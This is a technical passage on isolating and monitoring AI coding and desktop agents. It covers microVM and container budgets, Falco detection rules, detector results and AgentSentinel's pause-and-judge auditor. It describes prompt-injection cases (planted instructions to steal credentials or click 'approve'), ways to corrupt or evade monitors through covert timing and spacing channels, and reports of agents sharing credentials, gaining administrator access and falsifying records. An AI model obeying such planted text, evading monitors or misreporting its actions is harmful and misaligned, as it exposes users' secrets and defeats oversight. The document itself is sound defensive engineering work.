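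Agent Sandbox is an open-source project that adds such pools to Kubernetes and lets operators choose gVisor or Kata for isolation. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presented it in November 2025. Google Cloud states that its hosted version can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. These vendor figures describe handing over a sandbox that is already running. Google Cloud keeps suspended virtual machines in reserve to refill the pool cheaply.

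Yan and colleagues train coding models, and each attempt at a task needs a second sandbox to grade the result. Keeping a warm pool of sandboxes cut the wait for the second one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but it raised the processor time they had to reserve to 2.46 times the original amount, mostly for idle sandboxes. In three pairs of training runs, the pool brought no clear gain in training speed, so the team starts sandboxes on demand by default. A pool might still be worthwhile when a person is waiting for the sandbox.

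Snapshots avoid some of this waste. A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, from which the operator can start new sandboxes with the software already loaded. Sivaraman and colleagues restored a container with a large Python package in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while loading the package from disk took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. In Yan and colleagues' tests, CubeSandbox, a Tencent system that restores microVMs from snapshots, was faster than Agent Sandbox, which started a somewhat larger container from scratch. CubeSandbox took 0.08 seconds and Agent Sandbox took 1.45.

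Yan and colleagues at Amazon tested CubeSandbox by requesting about 10,000 sandboxes at once. In its best run, it delivered 8,943 of the 9,843 requested. The team cautions that it may have set CubeSandbox up poorly.

A restored machine also resumes with out-of-date connections. The system in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which copies a running virtual machine to try several actions in parallel, has to repair the network after each restore. Secrets are a worse problem, because every copy will contain any token that was in memory when the operator took the snapshot. The operator should add credentials only after taking the snapshot, and give each copy its own.

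Lambda also saves time by reusing microVMs. Each one serves a single function but may handle many successive calls, for up to 12 hours. Reuse is reasonable when every call runs the same customer's code, but an agent's task may have read a malicious web page, and the next task in the same microVM would inherit whatever the first left behind.

### How many tasks one compromise exposes

The benefit of smaller boundaries is easy to calculate if attacks are independent. Suppose an operator runs N tasks in groups of k, each group inside one trust boundary, and an attacker compromises each task with probability p. A group stays safe only if all k of its tasks do, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^k. Otherwise the whole group counts as exposed. The expected number of exposed tasks is therefore

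N(1 − (1 − p)^k)

With 10,000 tasks and a probability of one in a thousand, the attacker directly compromises ten tasks on average. The size of the groups determines how many others go with them:

| Tasks inside one boundary (k) | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | about 100 |
| 100 | about 952 |
| 1,000 | about 6,320 |

At first, exposure grows almost in proportion to group size. With 100 tasks per group, it falls slightly short of 1,000 because two compromised tasks are sometimes in the same group.

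When containers share a server, a compromised agent may escape its container and reach every task on that server. If it does so with probability q, the expected number of compromised tasks is N(1 − (1 − p)(1 − pq)^(k−1)). With 100 containers on each server, this gives 10 if no compromised agent escapes, about 108 if one in ten does, and 952 if all do. The benefit of a separate kernel depends on how much it lowers q.

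Real attacks are rarely independent, which can make the formula wrong in either direction. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 10,000 tasks install the same poisoned package and are compromised together. The expected number of compromised tasks is still ten, but it is ten for any group size, so separate kernels don't help. The operator has a small chance of losing every task instead of a near certainty of losing a few.

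The formula's result is too low when tasks can share what they find. OpenAI's agents shared credentials through their message board, even though each run had its own container. After the first discovery, the chance of the next agent going wrong was no longer one in a thousand. In practice, k is the number of tasks that can read what another task has written, and giving each task a new kernel does not reduce that number.

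### What else each task needs

The formula's best case holds only if the operator separates everything else the tasks could write to, and this separation accounts for most of the overhead.

Sharing a package cache saves the most time, because tasks with private, empty caches would download the same files thousands of times. A cache that tasks can read but not write keeps most of that saving if someone fills it beforehand. Tracekit Box takes this approach with its system image. Every microVM gets a read-only disk, and changes outside the project folder go into memory that is discarded with the machine. A bad package in the read-only copy would still reach every task. Agache and colleagues also advise against sharing files between different customers' microVMs, because one customer may be able to infer from timing what another has read.

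Every sandbox also needs a network address and its own rules for incoming and outgoing traffic. As the Amazon team increased the load, 19% to 25% of new sandboxes at each step failed to get an address on the first attempt. The team stopped at 12,000 requests to avoid using up the addresses it shared with other machines. The traffic rules raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, an increase about twelve times as long as a Firecracker boot.

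The team also found mistakes in those rules. In one check, an unrelated container could run commands in other tasks' sandboxes because the service that accepts commands required no password or token. In another, six sandboxes labelled as having no outside access reached the internet because only one version of the software applied the rule. The team has since fixed both faults. Neither involved the kernel, so microVMs would not have prevented them.

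If each task has its own credential, the operator has to issue, track and revoke 10,000 of them. Tasks should be able to add entries to the log store but not read or change them, or the store becomes another place where tasks can leave each other messages. As with Cowork, security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside a microVM, so the operator has to run a sensor in every guest or monitor only the traffic that leaves.

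Graphics processors are hard to divide among many virtual machines. AWS removed support for them when it built Firecracker, and Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hardware was not ready to give thousands of short-lived virtual machines direct access to devices. Most coding agents don't need a graphics processor, because the model runs elsewhere. A task that trains a model does need one, and the simplest safe arrangement is to give the task a whole server and wipe it afterwards.

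Estimates are most likely to leave out engineers' time. The Amazon team first rented a managed service, which then offered only one size of sandbox, did not accept the team's own images and by default allowed 30 starts a second. The team built its own system, Sandman, instead, and Yan and colleagues document 41 operational problems along the way. Ready-made software also needed work. Given a sudden burst of requests for 10,000 sandboxes, Agent Sandbox with its default settings delivered 1,124 and left 2,570 running after the client had gone. After the team added pacing and retries and spread the load over more servers, Agent Sandbox delivered all 10,000 in 547 seconds and left none running. Sandman took 308 seconds in the same test, though the team had tuned Sandman more.

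### A budget for 10,000 short tasks

The budget compares three ways to run 10,000 coding tasks that all start together. In the first, 100 tasks share one container on each server. The second gives every task its own container and the third gives every task its own microVM. The assumptions are these:

- There are 100 servers with 512 GB of memory and hardware virtualisation, at an assumed price of $6 an hour each. Each server runs 100 tasks, and the operator wipes it afterwards.
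- A task works for eight minutes, close to Zheng and colleagues' median, and has 4 GB of memory set aside. Every server already has the image.
- Creating 10,000 sandboxes takes 308 seconds, as it did with Sandman, whether they are containers or microVMs. Creating 100 takes no noticeable time.
- A microVM adds 150 milliseconds to boot, 5 MB for Firecracker, and 100 MB for the guest kernel and its own file cache. The last figure is a guess.
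- An attacker compromises one task in 1,000. A compromised agent escapes from a container in one case in ten and from a microVM in one in a hundred, and then reaches all the tasks on that server. These escape rates are guesses too.

| | Shared container | Container per task | MicroVM per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes to create | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time until the last task finishes | 8 minutes | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
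| Total time spent booting guest kernels | None | None | 25 minutes |
| Extra memory on each server | None | Negligible | About 10.5 GB |
| Cost of the servers | $80 | $131 | $131 |
| Expected tasks exposed | 952 | 108 | 20 |

Booting all the guest kernels takes 25 minutes in total, while the tasks do 1,333 hours of work. The servers have enough spare memory to hold the extra kernels. Based on Yan and colleagues' figures, fetching a separate image for every task would add about 13 seconds per task, or 37 hours in all, nearly 90 times the total boot time. With a 3.5 GB image, the network would carry 35 TB instead of 350 GB.

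Most of the rise from $80 to $131 comes from creating thousands of sandboxes at once, which takes the cluster's management software several minutes. An operator who can start the tasks gradually would avoid much of this increase.

Server costs are therefore no reason to stop at containers, but engineering time might be. Suppose setting up microVMs takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, and the operator repeats this run 100 times. The work then costs $80 a run and spares 88 tasks from exposure, or about 90 cents for each. That is worth paying if an exposed task can leak a customer's source code, but not if it only resizes public photographs. The result depends heavily on the guessed escape rates, and an operator who expects containers to fail less often than one time in ten should use a lower rate.

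### Which tasks justify which layout

Tasks can share a container when an attacker who compromises one would gain nothing new from the others. Converting a folder of public documents may qualify, as may running one team's checks on one repository without any secrets. The operator should still replace the container often, because every task that runs in it is exposed to the others.

A container for each task suits an organisation's own work on code it mostly trusts. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly run in a separate container for each request, partly to stop them interfering with one another. Amazon's Sandman, for example, created 3.1 million containers in two weeks, all on shared kernels, even though Amazon developed Firecracker. Yan and colleagues explain that microVMs would have required bare-metal servers or nested virtualisation, and that gVisor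 only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

They do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The code runs as root inside its container and without a seccomp filter, so the kernel is more exposed than it needs to be. Adding Docker's default filter would be a sensible first step for a similar system. gVisor is the next step if the task's software runs on it and the servers have no hardware virtualisation.

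A microVM for each task is justified when the tasks belong to different customers, run code from strangers or handle credentials that could damage a production system. In these cases, exposing a neighbouring task costs far more than 90 cents. On a developer's laptop, which may run only one agent at a time, Sandlock is attractive because it adds only a few milliseconds of overhead, but a microVM is practical there too and keeps a kernel flaw from affecting the rest of the machine.

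Hacking evaluations need more than that. An agent whose task is to exploit software will escape from containers more than one time in ten, and if it escapes half the time, the container layout exposes about 490 tasks instead of 108. Kingscote (2026), a security engineer, argues in *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but that hacking evaluations need a set of security systems around them. Trail of Bits' result suggests that the microVMs for these evaluations should run on servers that hold nothing else of value and have no route to any service except the model.

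## Falco: detecting an agent's suspicious system calls with rules

A microVM limits how far a compromised task can spread, but the operator still has to detect the compromise. Falco, an open-source monitoring program for Linux, compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. Its maintainers wrote most of the standard rules for servers. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a version of those rules on a coding agent for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Every session set off an alert, including the harmless ones.

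### From a system call to an alert

Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite, and one of the tests starts `cat` to print `~/.aws/credentials`. `cat` makes an `openat` system call to have the kernel open the file.

A sensor in the kernel records the call. Falco's *Kernel Events* describes two kinds of sensor: a kernel module and a program that runs in eBPF, the Linux feature that SysComb also uses. The sensor writes the call's type, arguments and result to a memory buffer, which Falco reads. If the buffer fills faster than Falco empties it, some events are lost.

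The recorded event contains little more than a process number, a call and a file name. Falco's libscap library collects the events, and its libsinsp library adds details, here including the command line, the chain of processes that led to `cat`, the user account and the container. These details are needed to connect `cat` with the agent.

Falco then tests the event against its rules. Each rule has a condition that is either true or false for a single event. If the condition is true, Falco fills in the rule's message and sends it as an alert. The settings that OpenStack documents let Falco write alerts to the system log or pass them to another program, such as one that sends email.

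O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Data Sources* describes plugins as Falco's other source of events. One plugin supplies a Kubernetes cluster's audit log. Falco's *Default Rules* suggests using this log where Falco cannot run on every machine.

### An alert does not stop the process

By the time Falco sends an alert, the kernel has usually carried out the call. Falco only detects, so stopping the process requires a separate program, such as Falco Talon. According to Falco Talon's *Rules*, a rule selects alerts by name, priority, tag or content, and lists the actions to run. An operator can test a rule with its dry-run setting before letting it shut down real tasks.

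Even an automatic response may come too late to save a credential. In a sample trace from King and colleagues, a program opened a credentials file and sent data to an outside address 5.3 milliseconds later. A stand-in server in the laboratory answered the connection, so a real theft would probably take longer, but no person could react in that time. The response should therefore include revoking the credential. Ending the task is still worthwhile because it prevents the next steps, which can take longer. At Hugging Face, agents took hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access.

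Someone also has to decide in advance which alerts end a task. OpenAI's alert of June 27 led to a correct diagnosis, but the run continued. Falco cannot suspend an operation while someone decides whether to allow it, so that requires another tool.

### A rule for cloud credentials

In July 2025 Falco had 90 rules, of which 25 came with the standard release. None of those 25 is designed to catch `cat` reading the AWS credentials file. One looks for `grep` and `find` commands that search for such credentials, and the rule on sensitive files covers system files such as `/etc/shadow`. An operator can add a rule like this one:

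```yaml
- list: agent_programs
  items: [claude, codex]

- rule: Agent child opens cloud credentials
  desc: A program started by a coding agent tried to open AWS credentials
  condition: >
    (open_read or open_file_failed)
    and fd.name endswith "/.aws/credentials"
    and proc.aname in (agent_programs)
  output: >
    Agent child opened cloud credentials | file=%fd.name result=%evt.res
    command=%proc.cmdline parent=%proc.pname user=%user.name
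    container=%container.id
  priority: CRITICAL
```

The rule has the five parts that Falco's *Rule fields* lists as required: a name, a description, a condition, an output message and a priority. The list at the top contains the agent programs' names, which the operator should check against the processes on the machine.

The first line of the condition uses two macros, which are named pieces of a condition that Falco supplies. `open_read` matches successful attempts to open a file for reading, and `open_file_failed` matches failed ones. Failed attempts are especially useful to detect in a sandbox, because they can reveal a hijacked agent before anything has leaked. Some will be innocent, since Amazon's own tools routinely look for this file.

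The second line matches the file in any user's home directory. The third checks whether any of the process's ancestors is one of the listed programs. The ancestors of `cat` in the example are the test runner, a shell and `claude`, so Falco raises an alert. The message gives the operator the command, the account and the container.

The rule misses a read by the harness itself, for example through Claude Code's built-in file tool, because a process is not its own ancestor. Adding `or proc.name in (agent_programs)` to the third line, inside brackets, fixes this. The rule can also miss a program that keeps running after its parent has exited. If each task has its own container, the condition can test for the container's image instead of the ancestors, which covers everything running inside. Neither form of the rule detects reads of a copy of the credentials under another name.

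### An exception for deployment

Now suppose the company also has an agent deploy new releases. A compiled program called `release` has to read the same credentials file, so every deployment raises a critical alert. Staff would soon ignore the rule, much as Claude Code's users tired of permission requests. The operator can add an exception at the end of the rule:

```yaml
  exceptions:
    - name: release_tool
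      fields: [proc.exepath, container.image.repository]
      comps: [=, =]
      values:
        - [/opt/deploy/bin/release, registry.example.com/deploy]
```

Falco now skips the alert only if the program's full path and the container's image both match the exception. Another program in the deployment container still triggers the alert, as does `release` in any other container. The exception uses the full path because an agent could give any program the name `release`.

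An agent that can write to `/opt/deploy/bin` could replace the tool, so that folder should be read-only. As a second check, one of Falco's 25 standard rules raises an alert when a container runs an executable that was not in its original image.

The exception covers everything the tool does with the file. If `release` has a debugging option that prints the credentials, an agent can use that option without triggering an alert, just as Cowork's allowlist entry permitted uploads to a stranger's account. The credentials are safer if they are available only in the deployment container and only during a deployment.

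### What happened when the rules met an agent

King and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services recorded 4,047 sessions. In each one, an agent, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model), worked on one request in a new container and could use files, a shell and the web. The researchers kept each session's system calls and application records, meaning the prompt, the transcript and the descriptions of the available tools.

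The sessions cover 17 threat models, each combining an attacker's entry point and goal. In one, a file contains instructions to steal credentials. Others use a poisoned web page, a poisoned memory file or a harmful request from the user. The researchers also altered 31 real tool servers to imitate attacks on the companies or volunteers who supply them. All the credentials were fake.

A session counted as malicious only if the attack visibly took effect, which happened in 1,358 sessions. Another 2,293 counted as negative. About half of those contained no attack, and in most of the rest the agent never used the poisoned material. The researchers left out 396 ambiguous sessions.

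They then took the default Falco rules, which they say number roughly 100, and adapted the ones that could work on their recordings. If any alert counts as a detection, the rules flagged every malicious session and gave a false alarm on every other session, so an alert did not help distinguish between them.

The rules worked poorly because an ordinary agent behaves like an intruder on a server. Claude Code starts a shell to run commands, opens files such as `/etc/passwd` while loading libraries, and writes hidden temporary files. The adapted shell rule fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. The median harmless session and the median malicious session each started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. The harmless one opened 633 files and the malicious one opened 674.

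Harmless and malicious sessions differed mainly in their extremes. The most active 1% of harmless sessions each opened at least 7,652 files, while the most active 1% of malicious sessions each opened at least 235,186. A Falco rule tests one event at a time, so another program would have to count the events to detect such high activity.

### Would a standard installation be as noisy?

Probably not, because the adapted rules seem broader than the ones Falco loads by default. The adapted rule on hidden files fired in almost every session, but Falco leaves that rule out of the standard release and disables it even for those who install it separately. Falco's own shell rule applies only when a program on a specific list, such as a web server, starts the shell. Falco's long-standing list of sensitive files includes `/etc/shadow` but not `/etc/passwd`.

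The three noisiest rules in the study would therefore probably raise few alerts about an ordinary coding agent. The default rules are still not a good defence, because they would also miss `cat ~/.aws/credentials`. The rule on executables that were not in the container's image is more likely to cause false alarms, because a coding agent may compile and run new programs all day.

### Comparing Falco with trained detectors

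King and colleagues also scored each session by the number of different Falco rules it triggered. They evaluated these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

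Falco's rule count scored an average of 0.572 across seven families of attack, ranging from 0.42 for attacks that try to persist on the machine to 0.78 for those that exhaust its resources.

The researchers compared Falco with ten detectors that learned from recorded sessions. To test each detector on unfamiliar attacks, they left one family of attacks out of its training data or examples and then tested it on that family. The table gives the average AUROC for Falco and five of the detectors.

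| Detector | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco's rule count | – | 0.572 | – |
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, a language model shown 14 examples | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model trained on the sessions | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
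| Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Seven of the ten detectors did best when given both system calls and application records, and all ten did on familiar attacks. The two sources complement each other because they record different things. When an altered tool secretly copied credentials into a log, the transcript looked normal. Detectors using system calls averaged 0.976 on familiar attacks of this kind, compared with 0.586 for those using application records. When a planted document changed which references the agent cited, detectors did better with application records (0.906) than with system calls (0.703).

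Llama's score of 0.922 is the highest in the table, but it probably overstates how much system calls can reveal. The researchers' fake thefts used network addresses reserved for documentation, which no real thief would use. When they removed most addresses and temporary file names from the data and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. XGBoost, which never received addresses or file names, scored 0.750 from system calls. About 0.75 therefore seems a fairer estimate for system calls alone.

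AUROC also does not show how many alerts the staff would have to read. For familiar attacks through altered tool servers, XGBoost with both kinds of evidence detected 92.2% of the malicious sessions and gave false alarms on 3.8% of the others. At those rates, if an operator ran 10,000 tasks and ten were malicious, the detector would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 380 false alarms.

A stricter threshold would still catch eight or nine attacks with only about 88 false alarms. A security team could review that many sessions, but it could not reasonably let the detector end tasks automatically, because about ten of every eleven tasks the detector stopped would be harmless.

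Checking tools before they run is a weaker substitute. The researchers tried a Cisco scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording. It detected 15.9% of the attacks made through altered servers and raised false alarms on 16.3% of the negative sessions. Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 changed what the server did without changing its description.

### Attacks that system calls do not reveal

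King and colleagues identify three kinds of attack that leave no recognisable trace in either system calls or their application records. A tool can return false information, hide a message in the spacing of its text, or send information through the timing of its calls. Detecting these would require other sensors, such as a program that checks the content of each answer.

Other attacks use system calls that look ordinary. The theft through Cowork, for example, consisted of file reads and network connections of the kind that Cowork makes all the time. A program can also read its own environment variables without any system call, so Falco cannot detect the program reading a key stored there, only what it does next.

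A rule on `openat` may also miss files opened through `io_uring`, which lets programs open and read files through a shared queue without an `openat` call for each one. Docker's default filter blocks `io_uring`, which is a good reason to keep the filter even when Falco is running.

### How far the results apply

The recordings came from strace, a standard Linux tool that logs a program's system calls, and covered 15 types of call. The study therefore tested a translation of Falco's rules, without Falco's own sensor or the details its library adds. The researchers had to omit rules that depend on cloud services, Kubernetes logs or a process's special privileges. Some of those rules might have distinguished the sessions better.

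The researchers planted every attack, and the study's design gave the agent no reason to evade the sensor. In three of the 17 threat models, the agent refused, so no attack succeeded. The agents that OpenAI lost control of were much more capable and persistent, so a detector might do worse against them.

Almost all the data came from one model and one harness, so the researchers recorded another 592 sessions with a larger model, Mistral's Devstral 2, in a simple harness of their own. XGBoost scored 0.842 on these sessions and Llama 0.849, but TabPFN fell to 0.662. TabPFN had relied heavily on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates but the new harness often doesn't. Operators who change harnesses should expect to retune both rules and detectors.

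All detection took place after the sessions had ended, so the study shows how well the evidence separates harmful from harmless sessions, but not whether a detector would have recognised an attack in time to stop it.

### Which task made the call?

An operator who wants to stop a task has to know which task caused the alert. King and colleagues gave every session its own container and its own copy of strace, which follows the session's first process and all its descendants. No process in another container can descend from that first process, so each log contains only one session's calls.

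They checked this by running 30 sessions, three at a time, with a distinctive label in each session's commands and files. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's label. Matching each call to a particular tool request within a session is harder, and they did not attempt it.

Falco instead uses one sensor for the whole machine and adds the container's identifier to each event. Investigators can then trace an event to a task if the harness records which container ran which task, and when. The time matters because a container from a warm pool starts before it has a task, and some operators reuse containers. If several tasks share a container, the identifier narrows the event only to that group. Agents inside code editors and desktop applications have no container boundary, and the researchers leave them to future work.

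When an agent acts through a shared service, Falco can fail to link the resulting system calls to the agent. For example, if an agent asks a package server to store a file, the server's process makes the system call, and Falco attributes it to the server. The server's own records are more useful for tracing the request if each task has its own credential, but tasks in OpenAI's runs did not have separate credentials.

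### Where the sensor has to run

The sensor has to get its events from whatever handles the task's system calls.

| How the task runs | What a sensor on the host records | Where the task's own calls are visible |
|---|---|---|
| In Sandlock or an ordinary container | The task's system calls | In the host's kernel |
| Under gVisor | The calls that gVisor itself makes | In gVisor |
| In a virtual machine or microVM | The virtual machine program's work, such as reading disk blocks | In the guest kernel |

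gVisor only imitates Linux, so an operator cannot load Falco's kernel sensor into it. The record has to come from gVisor, which can report the calls it handles to an outside program. Before relying on this, the operator should check that the installed version of Falco accepts those reports.

In a virtual machine, the sensor can run in the guest kernel. If each task has its own microVM, 10,000 tasks need 10,000 sensors, and a stripped-down guest kernel may lack features the sensor requires. Anyone who takes over the guest can also switch the sensor off. OpenAI's agents became administrators of their virtual machines on July 9, so they could have switched off a sensor running there.

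The guest should therefore send events as they occur to a store it cannot read or change. The operator should treat sudden silence from a running task as an alert, and should also monitor network traffic from outside the virtual machine. Strace has a similar weakness when it runs inside the container, as it did in the study. A malicious agent could in principle interfere with it, although the attempt should appear in the log.

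The simplest way to test any Falco setup is to put a fake credentials file in the sandbox, have a harmless program open it, and check that an alert arrives with the right task's name.

### What monitoring costs

Strace interrupts a program at each recorded call, while Falco's sensor records the call and lets the program continue. An average session in the study produced about 3,500 events. Rossi and colleagues measured 5.2 microseconds for a simple call that seccomp passed to a supervisor. As a rough estimate, if each event added that much time, the session would take 18 milliseconds longer, too little for a user to notice.

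For a session that opens 235,000 files, the same assumption gives a delay of just over a second. These estimates come from another mechanism, not from measurements of Falco. Falco also uses processor time to test the events, and a microVM needs memory for its own copy of Falco. Timing a typical build with and without the sensor would give a better figure for a particular machine.

Staff time is likely to cost more. If each of the 380 false alarms in the earlier example takes five minutes to check, the team spends nearly 32 hours on them.

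### Monitoring built for agents

Sysdig, the company that originally developed Falco, now sells a product for monitoring agents. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the product builds on Falco and records kernel activity and the harness's tool calls. Sysdig says it can hold risky actions for approval, block them before they run, and kill a process that gets past these controls. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

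Sysdig also says that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. This is plausible, since one command can start many programs, and it suggests that the log leaves out much of what happens on the system. Loris Degioanni, the company's technical chief, proposes treating any disagreement between an agent's report and its actions as a detection. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July, which is the kind of disagreement this check is meant to detect. Degioanni adds that an agent cannot rewrite its interactions with the system, but this is true only if the agent does not control the machine that records them.

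One rule in Falco's own collection suits coding agents, although users have to install it separately. It raises an alert if a network tool starts while npm, the package manager for JavaScript, is installing a package. For JavaScript packages only, this addresses the gap in the Sandlock policy, which leaves the network open during installation.

Operators can also derive rules from the sandbox's policy. Falco has a rule that raises an alert on any outgoing connection to an address not on a list of allowed addresses. Falco's maintainers have deprecated the rule and leave it disabled, because operators must first study their servers' normal traffic to write the list. For a sandboxed agent, the list already exists and may contain only the proxy. A connection to any other address then means that the sandbox failed to block it. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, such a rule could have raised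 an alert at the first connection to the open internet, months before the company searched its records.

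## AgentSentinel: pausing a desktop agent before a sensitive operation

AgentSentinel, a research system that appeared in September 2025, suspends a process before a sensitive operation while a language model checks whether the operation fits the user's request. Falco usually sends its alert after the kernel has carried out the system call. AgentSentinel is meant for agents that operate a whole desktop, where one task can easily reach another's accounts and files.

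### What tasks share on a desktop

An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot and returns mouse clicks and keystrokes. It can use whatever the user has open, including the browser, the file manager and the clipboard. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) explains that, because of the browser's cookies, the agent's requests count as the user's own at every site where the user is signed in.

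Browsers use the same-origin policy to stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages. The policy doesn't restrict an agent, because it reads pages and clicks buttons as a person would. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note planted on the page claims that an access review is holding up the work and tells the agent to choose the positive option on the next screen. The user never mentioned that screen, which is another service's consent page.

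A page the agent reads for one task can therefore lead it to misuse an account the user opened for another. The clipboard and the downloads folder link tasks in a similar way. For example, a password copied in the morning may still be on the clipboard in the afternoon.

### Separate profiles and disposable desktops

The remedy is to start each task with only the accounts and files it needs.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What the user loses |
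|---|---|---|
| A browser profile for each task | Cookies, saved passwords, open tabs | Existing logins, extensions and history |
| A separate Windows session for the agent | Also the desktop, clipboard and input devices | The agent's access to windows the user has open |
| A disposable virtual desktop for each task | Also files and installed programs | Installed applications and settings; files have to be copied in and out |

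Browser profiles are the easiest to set up, but they normally belong to the same user account, so an agent with a shell may be able to read the other profiles' files. A disposable desktop, which the operator deletes after the task, prevents this. However, the user has to sign in again each time, often with a second factor, and a full desktop needs more memory than a microVM that only runs commands.

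Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a middle course, off by default in its preview, that gives the agent its own Windows account and desktop. The separate session also keeps the agent away from the user's clipboard and input devices, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). For common operations, this takes fewer resources than a full virtual machine, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*. But the agent can still have access to folders such as Documents and Downloads. The workspace also belongs to an agent rather than a task, so two tasks for the same agent may share a browser and its logins.

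None of these arrangements helps if the planted text is on a site the agent must use for the task. In an example from *Prismata* (2026), a user asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop. One review contains an instruction to post the user's credit card details in a reply. The agent has to read the reviews and use the shop account, so the operator needs some check on what it does there.

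### How AgentSentinel suspends an operation

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a client and a monitoring server. The client, 170 lines of Python, runs in the harness and sends the conversation to the server before each tool call. The server traces what the call does to the computer. An agent cannot tell the server to stop tracing, because the protocol between them has no such command.

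The server collects events through 16 kernel probes that use eBPF and Linux Security Modules, the kernel's checkpoints for access decisions. The probes report when a process starts, exits or sends a signal to another process. They also report when it opens, deletes or renames a file, and when it makes or accepts a network connection. A record of name lookups lets the server match network addresses to host names.

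The operator decides which events are sensitive by setting a policy for each probe. In the researchers' tests, the policy covered the agent's process and its descendants down to the fourth level, counting the agent as the first. When an event matches the policy, AgentSentinel suspends the process and takes up to four steps:

1. It applies fixed rules, which settle the clear cases.
2. If the agent has started a new tool call, a language model updates a short summary of the task.
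3. It looks for an earlier approval of the same operation. Approvals can last for one use, for the current task or for all tasks.
4. If there is none, a language model judges the operation. The model receives the task summary and the chain of processes behind the event, with their commands, files and connections.

AgentSentinel then resumes the process or kills it. If it kills the process, the client adds a security alert to the tool's error message so the agent can try another approach.

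The model needs the summary because some decisions depend on the user's request, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) argues that kernel monitoring alone cannot support them.

AgentSentinel limits auditing to 110 seconds per process because tools time out if they wait too long. Once a process uses up this time, it continues without further checks, although AgentSentinel still logs its actions. A busy process could therefore reach a harmful operation after the checks have ended. It would be safer to keep the process suspended until a person reviews it.

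### A harmless click and a planted instruction

In one of the paper's cases, a user asks to view a web page. The agent takes a screenshot and clicks the browser's icon. The tool call contains only screen coordinates, so a guard that reads tool calls can't determine what the click will do. AgentSentinel detects that a browser has started, which fits the request, and lets it run. If the model also marks the browser as safe for the task, AgentSentinel doesn't need to query the model again when the browser next starts.

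When a user clicks an icon, the desktop's panel normally starts the program, so the browser may not count as one of the agent's descendant processes. Operators should test this case on their own desktop.

Now suppose the web page contains a hidden instruction to run a program that reads the user's private SSH key. The agent obeys and starts a shell, which starts the program. AgentSentinel suspends the program when it tries to open the key. No rule or earlier approval applies, so the model compares the event with the summary. Viewing a web page does not require a private key, so AgentSentinel kills the program.

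This works only if the summary is accurate. The model writes it from the conversation, which includes whatever the tools returned, so text planted in those results can influence the summary. Hu and colleagues tried five attacks on AgentSentinel's own components with each of four models. Three of the 20 attempts succeeded, one of them by corrupting GPT-4o's summary.

The consent page from *The Agent Clicks Approve* is a harder case. The browser is already running, and clicking "approve" sends another encrypted request to a website without starting a program or opening a private file. AgentSentinel would therefore probably not suspend anything, even though this kind of harm is the most specific to desktops.

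Detecting it requires a check on the click itself. *OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for such checks. The guard receives the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, and must allow the action, block it as unrelated or block it as unsafe. A check can be fast if it is narrow. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes one that takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor to verify whether the agent is about to click on the right object. But the screen can change between the screenshot and the click, as *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent may click on something that was never checked.

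### Results on 60 attacks

Hu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 60 attack scenarios, each built on an ordinary task. Some add a malicious instruction to the user's request or hide one in a PDF. Others replace common programs with altered versions, or exploit a model's tendency to invent package names. Ten come from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark with simulated banking, email and Slack accounts.

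The tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent, which had a shell, a file editor and control of the screen. In each test, the same model ran the agent and judged its operations.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Successful defence | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 93.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
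| GPT-4-Turbo | 82% | 61.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Average | 87% | 79.6% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

In the remaining runs, the agent failed at its task or the attack failed by itself.

When the researchers ran the auditor without the system events, it judged only the conversation and the tool calls, and its average success fell from 79.6% to 29.2%. King and colleagues likewise found that most detectors did best with both kinds of evidence.

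Most false alarms involved `apt`, the program that installs software on Ubuntu. In one task, the agent needed a tool to extract text from a PDF. With GPT-4o as auditor, AgentSentinel blocked the installation, then blocked an attempt to build the tool from source, and the agent gave up. Another false alarm, specific to screen control, occurred when an agent typed a command into a terminal in two steps. AgentSentinel judged the command before it was finished, when it named the wrong folder.

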